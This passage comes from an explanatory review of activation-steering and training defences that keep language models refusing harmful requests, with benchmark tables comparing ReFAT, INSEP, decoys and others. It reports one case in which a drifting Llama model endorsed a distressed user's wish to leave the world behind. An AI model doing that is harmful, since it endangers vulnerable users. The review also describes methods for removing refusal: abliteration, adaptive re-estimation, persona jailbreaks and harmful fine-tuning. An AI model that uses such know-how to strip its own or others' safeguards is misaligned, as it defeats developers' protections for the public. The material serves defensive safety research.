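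In their first experiments, the activations for safe images also leaned toward refusal, apparently because images in general shift activations that way. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for images of random colours. Without the correction, the vision model Molmo2 refused to describe 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones. With it, the model refused 7.3% of safe images and 68.1% of unsafe ones.

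Across five models, the full method raised refusals of unsafe images by 25–68 points and refusals of safe ones by 0.5–10 points. On a video jailbreak test, it raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. Qwen3.5's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

Most of the method's selectivity came from the correction that made the refusal signal more accurate on images, and much less came from steering in only one direction. When D'Incà and colleagues let the method steer in both directions, refusal rates in three models changed by at most 0.4 points, and scores on a general benchmark fell by 0.5–1.9 points.

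### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Some attacks ask the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a defence that keeps the model close to its usual character. They recorded activations while models answered questions as themselves and while they played 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a prophet. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's usual character minus the average for the roles it fully played.

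Activation capping sets a floor τ for an activation's component along this axis, v:

x becomes x − v · min(x·v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5 and v has length one, capping raises a component of 3 along v to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. The size of the push depends on how far the component is below the floor, so capping needs no separate harm detector or fixed steering strength.

Lu and colleagues tried several floors and ranges of layers. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the components they measured across ordinary answers and role-play. They report that this is close to the average for ordinary answers, so capping probably makes small changes to many of them too. Capping worked best when applied to several middle-to-late layers at once (8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B).

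The test of capping used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3–88.5% of the time across three models. The same kinds of harmful question, asked without a persona, received harmful answers 0.5–4.5% of the time.

In tests on Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

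This is a large reduction, but a 60% cut from a success rate of 65–89% would still leave 26–35% of attacks succeeding. Lu and colleagues also chose the floor and the layers by comparing results on these jailbreaks and benchmarks, so performance on new ones might be somewhat worse. None of the four benchmarks measures over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues instead steered models toward the Assistant by a fixed amount, some models refused slightly more often, but most answers redirected the user to something harmless.

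A model can leave its usual character without becoming harmful. Playing an angel moved Qwen about as far from the Assistant as playing a demon did, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately (0.39–0.52) with harmful answers to a later question. Capping is therefore better suited to persona attacks than to requests that hide their purpose without changing the model's character.

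Capping may also help in conversations where nobody is trying to attack the model. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from the Assistant when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one of these, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, the model treated them as signs of serious distress. This is only one conversation, but it shows a kind of harm that a filter for harmful requests could miss.

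### Floors that don't transfer between languages

Lu and colleagues set their floors using English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested whether the same floors suit Qwen3-32B in 30 other languages. They measured where the model's ordinary answers lay along the English axis, averaged over the layers that Lu and colleagues capped.

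Only English had an average above the floor. In each of the other 30 languages, capping would push the average ordinary answer upward, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. Capping would therefore be closer to uniform steering in those languages, whereas in English it mainly limits unusual behaviour.

Yoo and colleagues didn't run the capped model, so their results don't show whether this would damage its answers. Steering toward the Assistant might even make the model safer. In their separate test of a persona jailbreak across nine languages, adding a fixed push toward the Assistant reduced the share of answers that gave clear, useful help with a harmful request from 51.1% to 22.9%.

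The axis therefore transferred across languages better than the floor did. Axes calculated separately for each language had a cosine similarity with the English axis of 0.91 for Spanish but only 0.38 for Swahili. Even so, a strong push along the English axis reduced harmful help about as much as a push along the language's own axis. A host could probably use one axis for many languages but would need to set and test the floor for each.

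### Attackers who adapt

Selective methods still have to work against attackers who adapt to them. Many of the tests use prompts fixed in advance. The harmful requests in *PatchBench*, for example, had all succeeded against the unsteered model, and nobody had rewritten them to get past the steering. Attackers can search for prompts that evade activation-based detectors, and *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a steering defence for AI agents, reports that every runtime defence it measured was vulnerable to such searches.

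Average success rates also make a defence look stronger than it is against someone who can try several attacks. AlphaSteer resisted an average of 92% of attempts across seven attacks on Llama, but one of those attacks, Cipher, succeeded on 37 of the 100 questions. The model therefore resisted all seven attacks on at most 63 questions.

The models in these tests are also mostly small. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well AlphaSteer works on larger models or on reasoning models. Lu and colleagues tested capping on larger models, but turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. A model that reasons before answering may leave its usual character or change its decision partway through, so a method that checks only the prompt could miss the point where steering is needed.

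### Who can enforce it

A company that hosts a model can apply any of these methods to every conversation, and its users can't change them. Xiong and colleagues assumed this setup in their jailbreak experiments. The host need not have trained the model. For example, a clinic that offers patients a chatbot based on an open-weight model could cap the model's activations.

The host could also use a separate filter. Once CAST has flagged a prompt, for example, the host could send a standard refusal without steering the model. CAST's selectivity comes entirely from its detector, so steering adds little if the only goal is to refuse. Steering is more useful when the model should continue the conversation more safely, which is the aim of capping and AltSteer.

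People who run the weights themselves can leave out the condition vector, AlphaSteer's matrix or the cap, because all three act through the software that runs the model. They can also use selective steering to remove refusal. Lee and colleagues reversed the refusal vector to stop a model from refusing chosen categories of request, and Sheng and colleagues warn that people could misuse their regression similarly. A defence against these users would have to be part of the weights and survive attempts to remove it.

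Even for hosted models, the evidence comes from experiments on open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether any developer steers a public service toward safer behaviour. *Golden Gate Claude* was a public demonstration rather than a safety measure. Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that putting methods such as capping into production was still an open challenge.

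## Can training make refusal hard to remove?

Training can make it much harder to remove refusal by erasing a direction, and the best recent defence leaves most models nearly as useful as before. But protection varies a lot between models, and several defences that did well in their first tests failed against stronger attacks. None of these defences reliably stops someone from removing refusal by fine-tuning.

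A defence for an open-weight model has to be in the weights from the first release. As Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, an attacker who already has the undefended weights can edit those instead.

### Refusing with the direction gone

One approach is to simulate the attack during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four types of jailbreak all moved activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the original component along that direction made successful jailbreaks fail. Erasing the direction could therefore simulate many attacks at once, with little computation.

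ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests while erasing the refusal direction from its activations in a random share of cases. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests as usual. Training changes the activations, so ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps. The table shows attack success rates after directional ablation. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples without the erasure.

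| Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Erasure produced most of the improvement in Llama and Mistral, but in Gemma about two thirds came from ordinary refusal training. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, stayed within a point of the originals. When the direction was missing, the defended Llama often still opened with a friendly phrase but then refused. It failed on some optimised prompts that pushed it into Italian or slang, perhaps because Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English instructions.

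*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which erases the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It computes this direction once in advance, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. It also starts some training refusals with the first 20–25 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop after it has started to comply. This addresses the weakness of safety training that affects only the first few tokens of a response. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

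*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents the third method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART tries the erasure at every layer, picks the layer where it makes harmful answers most likely, and trains the model to make those answers less likely with that erasure applied. On its own, ART cut attack success from 93% to 49% in Gemma3-1B and from 99% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%.

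These rates aren't directly comparable with ReFAT's, which look much better but were scored less harshly. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many versions of the edit (96 for Llama) produced a harmful answer. An attacker with one edited model would get harmful answers to fewer requests.

### Longer refusals and rerouted activations

*Extended refusal* changes the training answers instead of the activations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) suggests that one edit can remove refusal because ordinary safety training creates an isolated pathway for it. The paper proposes fine-tuning on longer refusals, which spread the signal over more tokens. According to Young, refusal rates fell by at most 10% after abliteration in the defended models, compared with 70–80% in the originals. The three models were small (1.5 to 7 billion parameters),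 and the attack was the standard one. Labunets's experiment with varied opening words supports the same conclusion.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, target harmful content instead of refusal. The method trains the model to change the activations it would otherwise use to write a harmful answer. The model may then fail to produce the answer even if it doesn't refuse. Xie and colleagues criticise the method because the output is often gibberish.

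Circuit breakers also protect some models much better than others. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested them on six model families. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of standard ablation attacks from 85% to 1% in Llama-3-8B and from 85% to 0% in Yi-1.5-9B, but only from 91% to 78% in Qwen3-8B and from 67% to 65% in Gemma-2-9B. Truong also found almost no protection in Gemma-2-9B. Without any attack, however, the defence raised the share of harmful requests that Yi answered harmfully from 27% to 50%.

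### Hiding or faking the signal

An attacker can only erase a direction after estimating it, usually from a difference in means. Two defences try to spoil the estimate.

Truong's method, AMRA, edits the weights that write the refusal signal so that they write small random vectors (aliases) instead. It then adjusts the later weights that read the residual stream so that they respond to the aliases as they used to respond to the signal. Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when the model refuses more. In Llama-3-8B, the score after abliteration was 7.8 with the aliases and 5.7 without, compared with 10.0 in the unedited model. In Gemma-2-9B, the aliases raised the score after abliteration by more, from −16.0 to −1.3, but it was still far below the original 7.1. AMRA also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K (school mathematics) from 56% to 34%.

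Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a much larger decoy. They modify a few little-used neurons to write a strong signal at right angles to the refusal signal when it is present. Suppose harmful requests average (6, 0) at some layer and harmless ones (1, 0), where the first coordinate is the refusal signal. If an earlier layer writes a decoy of 50 into the second coordinate on harmful requests, the averages become (6, 50) and (1, 0). The difference in means is then (5, 50), which points almost entirely along the decoy.

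An attacker who erases the estimated direction at every layer removes the decoy soon after it appears. When the refusal signal forms later, the activation is close to (6, 0), and the erasure removes only 1% of its refusal component. If the decoy were still present, erasing the same direction from (6, 50) would reduce the refusal component to about 1, the harmless average. This difference may partly explain why, in models that concentrate refusal in a few layers, the decoys worked better when placed before those layers.

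The decoys lowered the attack success rate after standard ablation to below 10% in all six model families. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one GPU, while the trained defences took hours. In Llama-3-8B, Muhamed and colleagues also tried an automated search over edits and an adaptive attack that remeasures the direction after each erasure, for up to eight rounds. The table shows attack success rates, with the adaptive attack's best round in the fourth column. RepBend is another defence that reshapes activations through training.

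| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated search | Repeated re-estimation | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |

(The decoy figure for repeated re-estimation comes from a version with several different decoys, which is better suited to that attack.)

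An attacker who knows that the first estimate may be wrong can make another. The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against each of the four defences, even though all four appeared to solve the problem when tested only with standard ablation.

Young describes another kind of decoy, which lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information.

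### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

The defences so far leave a measurable difference between harmful and harmless activations, even if it is misleading. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference itself, at least along the direction that attackers estimate. For each request they take p, the activation's component along the difference in means, and define separability as

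d = (average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (variance of p for harmful + variance of p for harmless)

If the averages are 6 and 1 and both variances are 1, then d = 25/2 = 12.5, and the two groups hardly overlap. If the averages move to 3.1 and 3.0, d falls to 0.005, and p is almost no help in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Shrinking all the activations equally wouldn't lower d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

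At each training step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts a small set of added weights to make them overlap. A model could achieve this by losing all ability to tell them apart, so three other terms in the objective train it to keep refusing what the original refused, keep answering what the original answered, and refuse even when someone has already written the start of a compliant answer for it. When Brugere and colleagues dropped the term for harmless answers, harm stayed very low, but only 59% of the model's answers were coherent.

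A toy model shows one way refusal could survive once this signal has gone. Suppose the first coordinate used to carry the refusal signal and is now about 3 for every request. The second is 5 for half of the harmful requests, −5 for the other half, and 0 for harmless ones. Harmful and harmless requests both average 0 on the second coordinate, so it contributes nothing to the difference in means. Erasing the estimated direction therefore leaves this coordinate unchanged, and a later layer can still trigger refusal whenever it is far from zero.

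Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B show that its activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after INSEP. At one layer of the original model, a random harmful request scored higher along the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After INSEP, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. But a linear classifier that also accounts for the spread of the activations still ranked such pairs correctly 99.9% of the time.

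Erasing that classifier's direction didn't work either. On a harm score from 0 to 1, the defended model scored 0.04 after this edit and 0.03 after the standard one, compared with 0.40 and 0.54 for the undefended model. The classifier's direction already separates the two kinds of request at the original model's first layer, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about rather than the decision to refuse. What carries that decision in the defended model is unknown.

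Reducing separability seems to be an important part of the method. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the separability term from the objective raised harm after standard ablation from 0.05 to 0.38.

### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains against harmful disturbances of the activations, and Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The comparison used five attacks. Four edit the weights, through standard ablation, the affine edit, a method that erases several directions, and an automated search. The fifth writes a compliant opening for the model's answer.

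A model that produces nonsense gets a low harm score, so they also measured answer quality and combined the results:

combined score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of original MMLU score kept, at most 1)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why both are needed. The combined score uses the average harm over all five attacks.

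| Defence | Combined score | Harm, standard ablation | Harm, automated search | Harm, opening supplied | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |
| ART | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| Booster | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 99% |
| LAT | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 87% |
| None | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 99% |
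| AMRA | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
| ReFAT | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |

AMRA had lower harm scores than INSEP against both standard ablation and the automated search, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent. INSEP's harm scores were low against every attack, and its answers were as good as the undefended model's.

The next table covers all eight models (seven for AMRA, which didn't fit Phi-4's design). The second column again averages harm over the attacks. The third uses only the most harmful attack on each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. The last column shows the lowest share of good answers across all models and all three quality measures.

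| Defence | Combined score, average attack | Combined score, strongest attack | Worst answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.56 | 0.32 | 62% |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.40 | 67% |
| LAT | 0.52 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Booster | 0.47 | 0.23 | 10% |
| None | 0.47 | 0.17 | 90% |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.23 | 93% |
| AMRA | 0.38 | 0.33 | 17% |

Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended version of at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. Some of the lowest harm scores came from models that had stopped working properly. LAT reduced the harm score of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless prompts. With ART, the same model often replied that it didn't understand the question. To check whether these replies only delayed a harmful answer, Brugere and colleagues asked again or told the model to continue. None of these 163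 conversations led to a harmful answer.

INSEP also had weaknesses. On Mistral-7B it reached only 0.63, just above ART's 0.61, and its harm score after standard ablation was 0.32. On Phi-4 it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10% to 22%.

### Why ReFAT's results disagree

ReFAT cut attack success from 53% to 10% in its original tests but barely helped in the benchmark. The three sets of experiments differ in several ways:

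| Experiment | Model | Attack | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Standard ablation | 53% | 10% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Standard ablation | 85% | 4% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Automated search | 89% | 85% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Standard ablation | 86% | 58% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Standard ablation | 0.80 | 0.73 |
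| Brugere and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Automated search | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The original result for Llama-3-8B holds up. Muhamed and colleagues used a stronger version of the ablation, judging by the rates without the defense, and ReFAT still stopped almost all of its effect. The automated search broke the same defended model. So part of the disagreement comes from the use of different attacks. ReFAT trains a model to withstand one kind of erasure, and an attacker who tries many variations can find one that the training didn't cover.

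The effect of this training also depends on the model. When Muhamed and colleagues trained five other models with ReFAT, attack success after standard ablation ranged from 0% in Yi to 58% in Mistral. Yu and colleagues had reported 21% for a Mistral model of the same size.

The benchmark's version of ReFAT may also be worse than the original. Brugere and colleagues had no public code to work from, so they rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers. They also trained ReFAT on different data. Yu and colleagues' original data included 5,000 harmful requests collected for adversarial training and 150 harmless prompts that sound alarming. Poorly chosen settings are a less likely problem, since the best of 100 tuned versions on Qwen2.5-7B still had a harm score of 0.67 after standard ablation. But tuning can't correct for unsuitable data or a mistake in the reconstruction.

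I trust the original figure for Llama-3-8B under a fixed attack, and I take the benchmark as evidence that ReFAT doesn't transfer easily. Neither gives a good estimate of how Qwen2.5-7B would do if carefully trained with ReFAT.

### How far to trust INSEP's lead

Brugere and colleagues built the winning defence, the benchmark and the combined score. They disclose a lot, including unfavourable results, but several of their choices favour INSEP.

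The attacks estimate the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training pool. One check suggests that this overlap didn't help the defence much. With prompts from a separate collection, the attack on Llama-3.2-1B still reached a harm score of only 0.03, compared with 0.49 in the undefended model. The check covered only one attack, on the smallest model size in the benchmark.

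INSEP also trains against supplied openings, one of the five attacks, and most of its rivals don't. Its lead doesn't depend on that attack, because without it INSEP's average combined score is still 0.79, against 0.54 for ART. The default settings probably put the rivals at a greater disadvantage. After a search over 100 versions of each defence on Qwen2.5-7B, the best combined scores were 0.76 for circuit breakers, 0.74 for AMRA and 0.73 for ART, all much higher than with the default settings. INSEP's best version reached 0.95. Despite its average of 0.76, the circuit-breaker version still had a harm score of 0.82 after standard ablation.

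Results also vary between training runs. When Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP with the same settings for another experiment, harm under the automated search was 0.08 instead of 0.17.

Another limit is that the tests didn't compare INSEP with DeepRefusal or extended refusal, or with the decoy method, which appeared later. INSEP may be better than all three, but nobody has compared them under the same conditions.

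The most serious gap is that nobody redesigned an attack to defeat INSEP. The attacks measured the refusal direction again on each defended model, but they didn't search for a new one by optimisation, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in undefended models. A modest change already helped the attacker. INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt, and when the attack could also read the direction from nearby tokens, the worst harm score in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training on all of those positions lowered the defended model's score to 0.13 but made training longer.

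### Attacks that don't need a direction

The automated search in the benchmark still builds its edits using the difference in means, which gives it little useful information in an INSEP model. The newer removal method that Young tested, which makes a model process harmful requests like harmless ones, doesn't need that difference. Young warns that defences built around the estimated direction may become less useful if attackers switch to such methods. Brugere and colleagues didn't include the newer method among their attacks. It would be a demanding test of INSEP because harmful and harmless requests remain easy to tell apart elsewhere in the model.

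Fine-tuning is a more familiar threat, and it defeats all of these defences. Brugere and colleagues left it out of the benchmark, partly because it doesn't distinguish between them. In a small check on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning gave a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without any defence. The other defended models scored between 0.71 and 0.79.

Some defences target fine-tuning directly, but they have the opposite weakness. Kuo and colleagues tested five of them on Llama-3.1-8B, and all five remained vulnerable to ablation. The table includes two of the five: TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. The attack success rates below use the harsh any-of-96 scoring for ablation:

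| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

Combining TAR with ART gives some protection against both attacks, but attackers would still often succeed. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which only strengthens refusal leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, where another attack can reach it. On this view, lasting protection would require a model that lacks the knowledge.

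### What a working defence would show about refusal

ReFAT's results on Llama-3-8B suggest that a model can learn to refuse while its refusal direction is missing, so refusal doesn't have to pass through that direction. The results also fit the idea that the bottleneck comes partly from how developers train refusal, but they don't show that the new mechanism is more spread out. Young cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions. An attacker would then need to look in a different layer, but could use much the same method.

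Decoys leave the original refusal signal in place, and it still controls the answer, so their success shows only that a difference in means can be a bad way to find that signal. A failed ablation is therefore poor evidence that a model has no refusal direction.

INSEP comes closer to changing the representation itself. It shows that a model can refuse harmful requests even when they have the same average position as harmless ones along the direction that attackers estimate. If removing a direction found by optimisation stopped an INSEP model from refusing, refusal would still depend on a single direction, just a different one. If such edits also failed, refusal would probably depend on many directions together or on a non-linear signal like the one in the toy example.

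Such a defence could also interfere with conditional steering. AltSteer decides when to steer by measuring how far activations point along the refusal vector. In an INSEP model, that measurement would probably no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A host could use a trained classifier instead, because the activations still contain the information needed to tell them apart.
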